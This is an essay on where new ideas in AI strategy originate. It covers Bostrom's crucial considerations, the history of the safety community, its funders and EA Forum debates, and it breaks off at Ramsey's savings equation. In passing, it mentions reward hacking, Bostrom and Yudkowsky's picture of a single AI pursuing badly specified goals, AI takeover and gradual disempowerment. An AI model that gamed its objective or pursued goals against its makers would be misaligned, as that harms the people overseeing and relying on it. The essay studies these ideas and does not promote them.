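# Where New Ideas in AI Strategy Come From: the AI Safety Community and Outside Fields

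## What a strategy consideration is and why its origin matters

AI strategy is the study of what people should aim for as artificial intelligence grows more capable. Its questions include which risks to work on first, whether to slow the technology down, how large a lead one developer should have over the next, and which institutions should exist before very powerful systems are built. Technical questions, such as how to train a model to refuse a dangerous request, are lower-level. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists, civil servants and staff at charitable foundations all work on AI strategy, and their conclusions influence grants, careers and sometimes law.

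A strategy consideration is an argument, idea or fact that bears on what to do about advanced AI at the level of goals and priorities. One argument from 2014 is that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because faster hardware would bring advanced AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. Many of the people who plan around such arguments belong to one fairly small community, and it is an open question how many of the arguments began there. The answer may help us judge whether that community has already found most of the considerations there are to find.

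### Crucial considerations, components and ladders

Most considerations adjust a plan slightly. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "crucial consideration" for the few that overturn it. The *Crucial consideration* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), traces the term to an article he wrote in 2007. Bostrom explained it in a July 2014 talk at All Souls College, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, using the example of a hiker who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker fine-tunes the bearing and works out how much water to pour away, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle may point anywhere. Every earlier calculation about the bearing depended on that needle, so the hiker can no longer rely on any of them.

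Bostrom also gave a more exact definition: a crucial consideration "radically changes" the expected value of pursuing a high-level subgoal. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The planner starts with a fixed standard of value, such as total welfare, and picks a subgoal that seems to serve it, such as funding a certain technology. With that standard unchanged, a crucial consideration shifts the subgoal's expected value, often from positive to negative. For people who doubt that welfare is the right standard, Bostrom kept a looser definition, under which a crucial consideration is an idea that shows the need for a major change of direction rather than a small correction.

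He also defined a crucial consideration component as an argument, idea or piece of data that isn't a crucial consideration by itself but has a fair chance of being a central part of one. One person can therefore supply a component years before someone else completes the argument. He used the term deliberation ladder for a series of crucial considerations that support opposite conclusions about the same subgoal.

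Bostrom's main technological example is nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom. Should a well-meaning group favour more funding for it?

1. Yes. It promises better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. No. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Yes. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and responsible people should get there before irresponsible ones.
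4. No. The responsible people already lead, so extra money only shortens the time left to prepare.
5. Yes, as much as possible. Nobody prepares seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a low base, takes longer.
6. No. Superintelligent AI or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger from nanotechnology if either came first, while nanotechnology would not remove the dangers from them.
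7. Do not oppose the funding either. A small group can hardly move a national budget, and the attempt would cost it the goodwill of scientists whose help it needs elsewhere.

The fifth step is the least obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project begun today would take thirty years, while one begun fifteen years from now, with better tools, would take ten. The early project would deliver the technology in year thirty and the late one in year twenty-five. If people prepare only while a project is running, the early start gives them thirty years to prepare and the late start gives them ten. The fourth step assumed that people prepare whether or not a project is running, and the plan reverses if that assumption is false.

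Almost none of these reversals depend on facts about molecules. The third is a claim about rivalry, the fifth about when institutions take a threat seriously, and the seventh about how scientists treat their critics. A chemist could know everything about molecular machines and never get past the first step or two. Bostrom also credited several of the steps to *Engines of Creation*, which the engineer Eric Drexler wrote long before he joined Bostrom's institute, so even the textbook example came partly from outside the institute. Bostrom did not think he had reached the last step, and he found it disconcerting that the practical advice kept switching.

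### The core safety community

The core safety community is the network of people who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI and cluster around a few institutes, web forums, funders and safety teams at AI companies. Its critics describe much the same group. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, follows earlier work in calling it an epistemic community whose members share methods and a commitment to working on long-term and catastrophic risk, and draw on overlapping funders. People disagree about its boundaries.

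The AI safety community began with two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2000, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports that MIRI was first called the Singularity Institute and gave up that name when Singularity University acquired the brand. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005.

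This history of FHI comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its own researchers, who warns that the account is partial. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Much of their early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. The focus shifted to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, becoming the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute also studied how present actions shape the very long run, which it called "macrostrategy". Sandberg describes much of this work as an attempt to discover new crucial considerations. For some years, then, a few people in Oxford were paid to look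 for them. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts.

The forums came from the same group of people. FHI helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and LessWrong grew partly out of it. Many researchers on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to human values) still post and argue on LessWrong. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community by outside observers, finds that four kinds of activity hold it together: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

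Machine-learning researchers joined in large numbers later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held conferences in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in January 2017, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from the second, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Between the two conferences, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists its five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective but defeats the objective's purpose, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Much of the research on that agenda now happens at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.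 Transformer describes these organizations as faster and better resourced than universities.

The AI safety community has grown quickly since 2023. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors in safety research, rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reports. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, puts the foundation's grants to groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table that is kept up to date, lists $400 million across 226 grants for 2025 alone and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. The two presumably count different things. The bulletin also forecasts increases from $60 million to $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large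 donors, and from nothing to $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation.

The same few funders recur across grants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among its main supporters Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another regular backer of work on catastrophic risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organisations that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute as a funder alongside private grantmakers.

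### The outside fields

An outside field is a discipline or profession with its own journals, funders and careers, so a person can succeed in it without the approval of AI safety organizations such as MIRI. People in five such fields have long been interested in AI or closely related questions.

Economists study how automation affects growth, wages and employment, and how its gains are divided between workers and owners of capital. Some of this research was done close to the safety community. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, made the estimate in an Oxford programme with close ties to FHI. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and widely misunderstood.

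Political scientists study why states race each other or go to war, when agreements between them hold, and how small groups take and keep power. Allan Dafoe, who set up FHI's AI governance programme in 2017, came from that discipline. He is a boundary figure, someone trained in an outside field who works in or close to the core community.

AI ethics scholars mostly study harms that AI systems already cause. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list the field's subjects as algorithmic bias, misinformation, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, damage to democratic processes, and the concentration of power and resources in private hands. AI ethics and AI safety had separate research centers by the end of 2017. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, opened in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social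 consequences, opened in November 2017.

Philosophers work on fairness and discrimination, on whether an AI system can be an agent with goals, and on what would give a machine moral status. They are the hardest group to place, because Bostrom is a philosopher and the safety community took much of its vocabulary from philosophy. Policy practitioners are officials, diplomats, legislators' staff and military planners. They know how export controls, treaties and emergency powers work in practice, but their ideas are harder to trace because they often write memos instead of academic papers.

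Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if AI safety is defined simply as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, it includes most of what the ethics scholars do, yet safety researchers often treat such work as marginal. They care about the boundaries of a field because these influence what its members read, whom they work with, which trends they take seriously, and whom politicians call as experts. If that is right, an argument from a labour economics journal will take longer to reach people working on AI strategy than an equally good one on LessWrong.

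### The inference from origins to diagnosis

People disagree about whether the core safety community still produces many new crucial considerations. If it now produces few, two explanations would fit. The maturity explanation is that early work found most of the important arguments and few remain. The narrow-attention explanation is that important arguments remain, but members of the community miss them because they search too few subjects. Counting recent ideas cannot show which explanation is right, since the count would be low under either.

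The origins of the ideas already in use might help show whether a lack of new ideas from the community reflects mature judgement or narrow attention. If people in outside fields were the first to state most of the major considerations that now guide the community, then its members have a record of missing things that others could see, which would suggest narrow attention. This inference also assumes that the outside fields still hold important arguments that nobody in the community has picked up. A community that had borrowed heavily for twenty years and used up those arguments would show the same origins but have little left to find.

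Bostrom's talk offers some support for both diagnoses. He gave four reasons why people who try to improve the very long-term future keep running into crucial considerations: they have little experience of such goals and get little feedback; the goals are hard to understand; humanity may be near a turning point in its history; and thinkers had recently acquired new tools for exploring such questions and had not yet exhausted them. Once those tools are exhausted, discoveries should become rarer, as the maturity explanation predicts, but new tools from another discipline could start them again. Bostrom's list of areas where crucial considerations might remain leaned towards ethics, decision theory and cosmology, with entries such as infinite value, simulated worlds and aliens. He said the list was not exhaustive, and elsewhere in the talk he puzzled over whether faster economic growth would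 be good or bad, so he was interested in a wider range of questions than the list suggests.

Funders should spend differently depending on which explanation is correct. A funder who believes the maturity explanation should treat the big questions as mostly settled and pay for execution by engineers who test models, lawyers who draft rules and people who can run an organisation. Another generalist strategist would be hard to justify. A funder who believes the narrow-attention explanation should expect the next important argument to come from a literature that few current staff read, and should hire economists, political scientists or former officials, or pay existing staff to spend a year among them.

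FHI tried something close to the second course. In 2018 it opened a two-year programme for young researchers, because applicants for its ordinary posts had seemed too absorbed in narrow topics. It also gave doctoral scholarships to students of law, clinical medicine, zoology and other subjects. That year Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, though hiring freezes left much of it unspent. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects $1 billion from the same foundation in 2026. One per cent of that would be $10 million, so a search on that scale is affordable if there is anything to find.

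A funder who wrongly concludes that the field's attention is too narrow pays for reading that turns up nothing, when the same salaries could have funded safety work. A funder who wrongly concludes that the field is mature may keep funding a plan that a missing argument would reverse. Bostrom recommended more analysis to find such arguments, but he also advised people to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to justify, because a later one may point the other way.

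## Four views on where new considerations come from

Much of the public debate about whether new considerations are becoming rarer has taken place on the EA Forum, mostly among insiders and near-insiders. They usually discuss AI strategy as part of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do today. Advanced AI is the most prominent of several topics within longtermism. Their answers fall into four views, though some people hold two at once.

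### Early work found most of the main considerations

In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Daniel (August 2020) asked the forum's readers what researchers had discovered since 2015. (Global priorities research is the academic study of which problems most deserve scarce money and effort.) Only insights first found in those years counted, not older ideas that had spread since. To show how big an insight had to be, Daniel gave three examples from before 2015: longtermism itself, the claim that human activity is more likely than nature to cause human extinction, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with results that by default may fall well short of the best possible. He thought the "unilateralist's curse" was borderline. This is the problem that when many well-meaning people can each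 take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if the rest think it a mistake.

In November Daniel concluded that probably nothing had qualified, and he published his comments on ten further candidates that people had suggested to him in private. He agreed that one of them, the idea that climate change makes other catastrophes more likely, was important, but he doubted that it was new. He gave a 60 per cent chance that Brian Tomasik, an early writer on the long-run future, had realised it before 2014. The advice to build a field of AI policy had redirected a good deal of money and effort, but he thought it was obvious, and closer to a chief executive's hunch than to a research finding. He thought the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible, came closest to being an exception, but he had reservations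 about whether the idea made sense.

Stefan Schubert, a researcher on effective altruism, joined Daniel's thread in December. He agreed that there had been few major insights recently, and thought this could be either because recent research was poor or because early researchers were so good that they quickly found most of the major insights. He thought the evidence favoured the second explanation. This explanation is easy to miss because people tend to judge a research group by its latest findings, and a group that made its best findings in its first few years will look worse every year after that.

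Ajeya Cotra, who helped decide where Open Philanthropy's money should go, gave a reason to expect this pattern. In answers that another user copied into the thread, she said that effective altruists had produced arguments early on that caused big swings in which causes people favoured. She put this down to the question being new, with low-hanging fruit still on it. Later progress should take other forms, and she listed some from after 2015:

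- better analysis of when advanced AI might arrive and how fast it might then improve
- descriptions of AI risks outside the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- scenarios with many powerful AI systems instead of one
- more quantitative debate about whether to give money now or later

None of this had settled anything, but all of it was useful to her.

Although Cotra believed that large surprises were mostly over, she thought the world should ideally invest much more in looking for new considerations. In her view, the main obstacle was that nobody had broken the big questions into pieces that newcomers could pick up.

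The weak point in Schubert's reading is that nobody knows how many insights a field of this size should have produced in five years. Daniel admitted that he had not thought much about what to expect and could easily be persuaded that he had expected too much. Another user, MichaelA, suggested that longtermist researchers had much less training than researchers in most academic fields, which could also explain a low count, though he had not checked. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since FHI received its large grant in 2018 and left much of it unspent.

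### The community looks in too few places

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gave the best-known recent statement of the opposite diagnosis. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) argued that the movement should take on the task of helping society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, at lower cost, and can learn as efficiently. He counted five areas that the movement currently works on (global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work such as recruitment) and proposed a list of sixteen.

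Three of MacAskill's eleven additions concern AI systems themselves: what character they should have, whether they can be well or badly off, and what economic and political rights they should hold. Four concern what people might do with AI: coups by those who control powerful systems, threats to democracy, mass persuasion, and tools that would help people reason and coordinate better. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over their economic and political roles. The remaining three are the governance of space, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) and macrostrategy. He thinks that, together, the AGI-related areas outside technical alignment and biological risk matter at least as much as those two.

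MacAskill thought so few people say this because hardly anyone still does cause prioritisation, by which he meant the search for new areas that deserve effort. People are busy with the problems they already have. Career incentives also keep them on those problems. Fellowships such as MATS train people for technical safety research, for which he estimated some employers were offering starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. He thought many of the other areas had almost no trained people, and someone who took up public campaigning could expect lower pay and more hostility.

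His remark has some support. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of survey results from 2015 to 2024, found that respondents gave research on choosing causes a lower priority in 2024 than in any earlier survey. The same was true of climate change, mental health and nuclear security, and only AI risk and animal welfare rose steadily. The complaint is also older than MacAskill's essay. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* called the idea of comparing causes the most valuable thing the movement had developed, and was mostly about how little progress people had made on it and how much they had neglected it.

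MacAskill made a more basic argument in reply to Nick Laing, who had commented under *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement could do a great deal of good without constant intellectual advances. MacAskill said that the next two decades would more likely than not bring more change and more intellectual development than the last couple of centuries, and that it would be very surprising if priorities set before such a period were still correct during it. This is a good answer to Cotra's low-hanging fruit argument, which works best for a question that stays the same while people study it, because MacAskill expects the relevant facts to keep changing. He added that social movements tend to get stuck on old priorities, as he thinks environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power.

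Most of the areas on MacAskill's list already had names and at least a few writers when he drew it up, so the list is better evidence of a shortage of people working on known ideas than of undiscovered arguments. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, came closer to saying that there were new ideas to discover when he commented that the landscape was underexplored and that the list would probably grow. He also said that his team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for, which suggests that a lack of money was not holding the areas back.

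Another commenter, cb, suggested a different reason why so few people work in new fields such as digital minds and AI character. cb argued that researchers there get little feedback and can find few mentors, so they can easily achieve nothing or set the field off in a bad direction. cb also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. If cb is right, some people have seen these areas and sensibly stayed away. MacAskill conceded that the areas could not yet absorb many people, and compared them to work on AI takeover in about 2014. According to the summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he still considers AI character one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future.

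Max Daniel thought the community was narrow in its skills more than in its topics. He agreed with Cotra that most of the easy ideas had already been found. He wrote in the 2020 thread that in the early years one person could have an insight and act on it, such as that the best charities do far more good than typical ones. He thought the remaining questions were too large for one person, just as no single scientist produces a scientific consensus. He concluded that the community needed to specialise and divide up the work, and should in many ways become more like academia.

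His example was statistics. People he mentored often brought him problems that were really statistical, and he could neither solve them nor think of anyone within easy reach who could, in a community where many people "worship Bayes's Rule" and few had taken a semester of applied statistics. He would rather have ten thorough papers on ten narrow questions than ten quick attempts at one big question, even if eight of the ten papers proved useless, because other people could build on the remaining two. He pointed to the economic historians who had compiled figures for output in past centuries. They presumably did not foresee that people would use those figures to argue about whether AI could transform the economy this century. (Daniel later warned that he had written some of these remarks off the top of his head and that a few were flippant.)

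Daniel agrees with Schubert that individuals had stopped producing major insights. Schubert sees this as a sign that the early researchers did well, but Daniel sees it as a reason to recruit people with other training and to rely less on "who happens to know whom".

### Useful ideas come mainly from people who share the community's assumptions

If recruiting more widely is the answer, outsiders who turn to longtermist questions should produce ideas the community can use. In *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, the forum writer OscarD (2025) looked for such ideas in a large academic collection of outsiders' work called *Essays on Longtermism*, reading part of every essay and all of some. He imagined himself as a junior adviser to the head of a large organisation such as Open Philanthropy, told to report any new idea that could significantly change what the organisation did. An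 idea counted if it was important enough to deserve serious research, even if it was not ready for use.

He found a "surprising dearth". His appendix sorts the thirty essays after the introduction into three buckets:

| OscarD's bucket | Essays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements of good ideas already in print | 4 | The case for strong longtermism |
| Work from a different worldview | 12 | The effects of a shrinking population |
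| Academic curiosities with little practical use | 14 | A chain of citizens' assemblies, each judging the one before |

He used "a different worldview" to mean one that departs from a set of assumptions he regards as standard. People who hold these assumptions judge actions mainly by their consequences and are not very averse to risk. They expect radical progress in AI this century, believe minds without biological bodies could matter morally, and think settling space will be very important.

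OscarD's response to the essay on population shows why the package matters so much to him. He agreed with almost everything in the essay, and said that falling population would be among the most important problems in the world if advanced AI were not coming this century. Because he expects advanced AI this century, the essay changed nothing for him. He responded in the same way to an essay on animals, which argued that the future will probably contain very large numbers of them. He answered that the proportion matters more than the number, and that in any future with many digital minds, animals would be a tiny share of all the beings whose welfare counts.

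This is the best argument for the view that insiders, or people who think like them, will supply most of the usable considerations. An argument changes a plan only in combination with the planner's other beliefs, and an expert who doesn't know those beliefs will seldom find the fact that would overturn them. OscarD concluded that funders should support philosophers who share the basic assumptions and want to affect decisions, or should give other philosophers a tightly defined question that already matters. He was "not very optimistic about funding random philosophers". For more practical work, he thought it sensible to hire people with other worldviews and choose their tasks carefully. He also wanted some open-ended research to continue, since nobody knows where the next great contribution will come from.

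MacAskill partly agrees, though he complains that some areas are neglected. He wrote in his essay that these areas benefit unusually from habits of mind that effective altruists cultivate, such as attention to scale and willingness to change their minds quickly. So he wants new topics but largely the same sort of people. When critics raised this, he said that the movement should not be the only hub for such work, but that at present almost nobody else was doing it. He compared this with the early days of alignment, when effective altruists and LessWrong readers did nearly all the work.

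Two critics thought the habits themselves were the problem. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on LessWrong, worried that effective altruism attracts people who are too sure of one kind of altruism, which is a handicap in a field that depends on philosophical judgment. Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, said in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement tends to think in terms of consequences and individuals, and that this had affected how MacAskill described the problems on his list. He pointed to nearby problems that look different, such as how AI will alter the development of culture or how power may move from individuals to structures that no individual directs. He didn't think he would want to double the number of people working in these areas if all the new people leaned towards consequentialism.

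OscarD's test has a related flaw. Twelve essays failed because their authors started from different assumptions, but a reader who sets such essays aside cannot learn from them that one of his own assumptions is wrong, which is what the most valuable crucial considerations show. An adviser to Bostrom's hiker who passed on only reports that trusted the compass would have discarded the report that it was broken. Shared assumptions were evidently not enough to produce a decisive essay either. OscarD thought that some of the fourteen curiosities came from writers who seemed to share his whole package of assumptions, and he found nothing decisive in those essays.

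OscarD did not give the book much weight as evidence. He thought the best explanation for its lack of new ideas was that such books are meant to make longtermism respectable enough for young scholars to build careers on it. He also thought that academics publish slowly, so new ideas reach blogs and working papers first. A third possibility was that new ideas are becoming harder to find. He called this a big claim if true, and one collection is only a small piece of evidence for it.

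cb, commenting here too, agreed that longtermist ideas are harder to find now than in about 2017 but had not learned it from the book, because an argument that is important, plausible, new and also publishable in an academic volume is much harder to produce than one that is merely publishable. cb added that people slightly overrate the big abstract ideas compared with facts about the present world, which are what make those ideas useful. OscarD accepted that it may still be easier to find important new considerations in empirical work. That narrows what his test can say about outside fields, since much of what an economist or a former official has to offer is knowledge of that kind, and philosophers wrote a large part of the book.

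David Moss, another commenter on OscarD's post, suggested that people spend less time on such questions than they used to. He thought this reduced the number of new ideas more than proportionally, because a person has more ideas in a hundred hours of thinking when many others nearby are working on the same things. Recent closures fit his suggestion. FHI shut in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre for philosophers and economists, reports that it closed at the end of July 2025. A shortage of new ideas since then is weaker evidence that few remain than the shortage Daniel described in 2020, when both institutes were open.

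### Most progress refines and spreads older ideas

Tobias Baumann, who works on s-risks, gave an answer in Daniel's thread that undercuts the other three views. He thought nothing since 2015 had been both new enough and major enough to qualify. He still thought research had made significant progress in those years, with most of its value coming from many smaller insights and from refining and spreading ideas that were not strictly new.

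One of Baumann's examples was patient philanthropy, the strategy of investing money now in order to give away more later. He called recent research on it significant even though the economist Robin Hanson had written about it in 2011 and Benjamin Franklin had arguably practised it in 1790. He also mentioned the wider range of causes that effective altruists now took seriously, including the danger from malevolent people in power, the welfare of invertebrates, and the governance of space. He put "discovery" in scare quotes for these because probably none of the recent work was the first to mention its subject.

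His last example was AI. Baumann wrote that in 2015 longtermists relied heavily on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and pursues goals that its makers specified badly. By 2020 longtermists disagreed about how fast AI would improve, whether to think of it as one unified agent, and how likely systems were to be aligned without special effort. Baumann counted this as a major change. But it was not a new insight, or really a single one, since many criticisms of the older picture date from before 2015.

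He distinguished between an idea that somebody has mentioned somewhere, perhaps somewhere very obscure, and an idea that enough people know for it to affect what they do. If most of the value lies in getting an idea from the first state to the second, people who look for whoever stated it first will often credit someone who had no effect on anybody.

Other exchanges in the thread support his view. When a reader proposed Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by software copies of human brains, the researcher Carl Shulman traced its two biggest ideas to a paper Hanson wrote in 1994. He thought readers should also see *Superintelligence* as a polished presentation of ideas that people in those circles already knew. Someone else proposed a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how little we can know about the long-term effects of our actions, but Daniel found the same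 basic problem in a 2013 forum discussion. Daniel came to accept that this may be normal, writing that one can almost always find similar earlier ideas in any research field.

If the value lies in refining ideas, outsiders could be very useful as critics even if they are never the first to state one. MichaelA guessed that spreading an idea takes only good communicators whom people respect, but that finding the few true and important ideas among many candidates is harder and might need research institutes. He had joined the movement in 2018 and said that much of this was guesswork. Five years after MichaelA wrote this, Jakob Lohmar made a similar point to OscarD. Lohmar wrote that many of the essays in the longtermism collection test an existing idea, and that without such tests there would be too many ideas and no way to tell the good from the bad. He added that in philosophy it is easier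 to publish a mediocre new idea than a good objection.

A drawback of Baumann's view is that if a loose resemblance is enough to make one idea a precursor of another, every idea has a precursor and none counts as new. Franklin's will left money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for two centuries, but he didn't explain when a philanthropist should prefer to wait. Whether he had the same idea as a modern economist depends on how much of the argument he needed to state.

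### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about when an insight counts as new. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt put this question to Daniel and sketched how an insight might develop. First, somebody suggests it as a joke. Later, somebody means it seriously but cannot explain it, then explains it in conversation and convinces a few people. A first blog post follows, which many readers find unconvincing. Perhaps a tenth of the community comes to believe the idea, someone writes a better account, and eventually most people accept it as a major insight. Cotton-Barratt thought the whole process might often take several years.

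Daniel would date the insight to shortly before a few people find it convincing in conversation, when there may be no written record. This dating favours insiders, because their friends remember what they said. Daniel relied on such guesses when he put odds on what Tomasik had realised before 2014. A historian who accepts only written texts will find later dates, and will sometimes credit an outsider who published while the insiders were still discussing the idea.

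Long delays also occur in other fields. Daniel cited a study of nearly 25 million scientific publications spanning a century, which found papers in every field that other researchers ignored for decades before recognising their worth. One was Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on artificial neural networks. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that a community is closed, unless the community takes longer to adopt outside ideas than its own.

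People also disagree about what counts as the same idea. A reader called Khorton thought that economists had promoted the idea of AI as a fourth industrial revolution and that longtermists had picked it up from them. Daniel replied that most of those economists expected growth to continue at roughly its usual pace, whereas longtermists had in mind an economy that doubles in a month instead of a decade. He added that some worries about AI on that larger scale went back to Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965. This answers Khorton's point about the economists, but all three men wrote decades before MIRI or FHI existed, so the idea still began outside the core community unless one counts them as members retroactively.

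The record of cases is just as unsettled. Someone who thinks that early work found the main considerations should expect the important ideas to cluster in the community's first years. Someone who thinks the community looks in too few places should expect outsiders to have stated many of the recent ideas first, and insiders to have noticed late. If shared assumptions matter most, outside ideas should have gone unused until an insider or a boundary figure restated them in terms the community recognised. Baumann would expect a long chain of contributors in nearly every case. The existing lists cannot decide between these views, partly because insiders made them largely from memory and partly because they conflict. For example, OscarD gave patient philanthropy and our ignorance of long-term effects as ideas that would pass his test for novelty, but Daniel had already rejected both as too old.

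The participants in these exchanges relied on impressions to judge how narrow the community's attention is. RobertM, a commenter who works at the organisation behind LessWrong, told MacAskill that at least a few people were already working on many of the areas he considered neglected, under the name of AI safety. In the same discussion of *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an academic called lilly said that serious thinking had moved from the forum to journals, magazines and podcasts, where authors reach more readers and face stricter editors. MacAskill said that most of the analysis now happens in person, in private chat channels or in unpublished documents. A quiet forum can therefore mislead in either direction, and measurements of how separate the research communities are provide better evidence than these impressions.

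These four people would interpret even a perfect record of the ideas' origins differently. Schubert's claim is that few main considerations remain to be found, and he could still believe this after learning that outsiders had first stated most of the known ones. MacAskill worries about ideas that the community has not yet taken up, which a list of adopted ideas would leave out. OscarD could reply that many outsiders had published arguments the community could not use, and that these should be counted too. For Baumann, the share of ideas credited to outsiders would depend mostly on how far back the historian looked.

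## How to decide who had an idea first and who counts as an insider

Two people can read the same documents and disagree about whether an idea came from outside the core safety community. They may date the idea differently or disagree about whether its author belonged to the community at the time.

### From a joke to a consensus

In Daniel's 2020 thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt sketched seven steps by which an insight develops, labelled T0 to T6. The date assigned to an idea depends on which step is chosen.

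| Step | What happens | Who would date the idea here |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Somebody suggests it as a joke | Almost nobody |
| T1 | Somebody means it seriously but cannot yet explain it | People who credit whoever had the thought |
| T2 | A few people accept it after a conversation | Daniel, who would pick a point about three-quarters of the way from T1 to T2 |
| T3 | A first blog post appears, and many readers find it poorly supported | Historians who want the first statement, meaning the earliest known text that makes the argument |
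| T4 | A tenth of the community believes it | People who ask when it began to affect plans |
| T5 | Somebody writes a more solid account | Historians who want the first full argument |
| T6 | Most of the community accepts it as a major insight | People who rely on surveys or general reputation |

Cotton-Barratt also asked when an idea starts to count as new and when it starts to count as major. The gap between the two affects any count of recent insights. Daniel wanted insights that were both new and major in the five years after 2015. If ideas take six years to get from T1 to T6, an idea from 2013 would be too old for his list, and one from 2017 would not be generally accepted until 2023. An idea that slow could qualify only if readers saw its importance before most of the community did. The length of Daniel's window may therefore explain some of the shortage he found.

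The choice of step also favours some authors over others. Bloggers often publish at T3, while their argument is still rough, but academics tend to wait until they are close to T5 because referees would reject anything less. If an insider and an economist have the same thought in the same month, the insider's first statement will probably be earlier.

### Forgotten papers and unpublished documents

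Researchers who study science call papers that go unrecognised for decades, like Rosenblatt's on neural networks, "sleeping beauties". Daniel gave two other examples: a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, and a 1936 paper on waterproof materials by Wenzel. Another reader, Nuño Sempere, suspected that sleeping beauties are more common in young fields.

A search for the earliest text will sometimes turn up a sleeping beauty (a work that went unnoticed for years) in AI strategy too, and its author will nearly always be an outsider. MIRI dates from about 2000, so the core community had no members before then. Further searching can only move the first statement of an idea to an earlier date, which makes it more likely to fall in the period when everyone was an outsider. A historian who searches thoroughly will therefore tend to credit outsiders with a higher share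 of ideas than one who searches quickly, even if both are honest.

But unpublished work can hide who had an idea first. Daniel said that some of the community's research existed only in private Google documents. He accepted that authors sometimes have good reasons for this, but thought others held back drafts because they overestimated the danger of spreading the information or the harm unpolished work would do to their reputations. Academics leave a better record because their promotions depend on publications, while officials leave a worse one because their memos may stay in a filing cabinet for decades.

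It is hard to tell who had a simple idea first, even when everybody publishes. Cotton-Barratt offered the thread one of his own, that people should give extra attention to risks that might arrive unexpectedly early, because nobody else will be able to deal with them. The earliest version he knew of dated from 2015, but he would not have been surprised if several people had thought of it before. MichaelA, who had read a good deal on the timing of donations and research, had not seen it in anything earlier. That is useful evidence, but it shows only that one well-read person had not come across the idea.

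### Who thought of patient philanthropy?

The longest argument in Daniel's thread about who had an idea first concerned patient philanthropy, the strategy of investing money now and giving it away later. Michael Dickens said that academics had worked out most of the theory long ago. He credited Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, with one new argument: most people discount the future too heavily, so a patient donor should compensate by giving nothing for now. Carl Shulman replied that people had discussed this since before effective altruism began, and named Robin Hanson as its keenest advocate. Trammell said he knew of no text in which Hanson made that particular argument. Over the next week they tried to find one.

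The oldest work that anyone mentioned was Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much a society should save. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *Give Later*, sets out the equation that now bears his name:

r = ηg + δ

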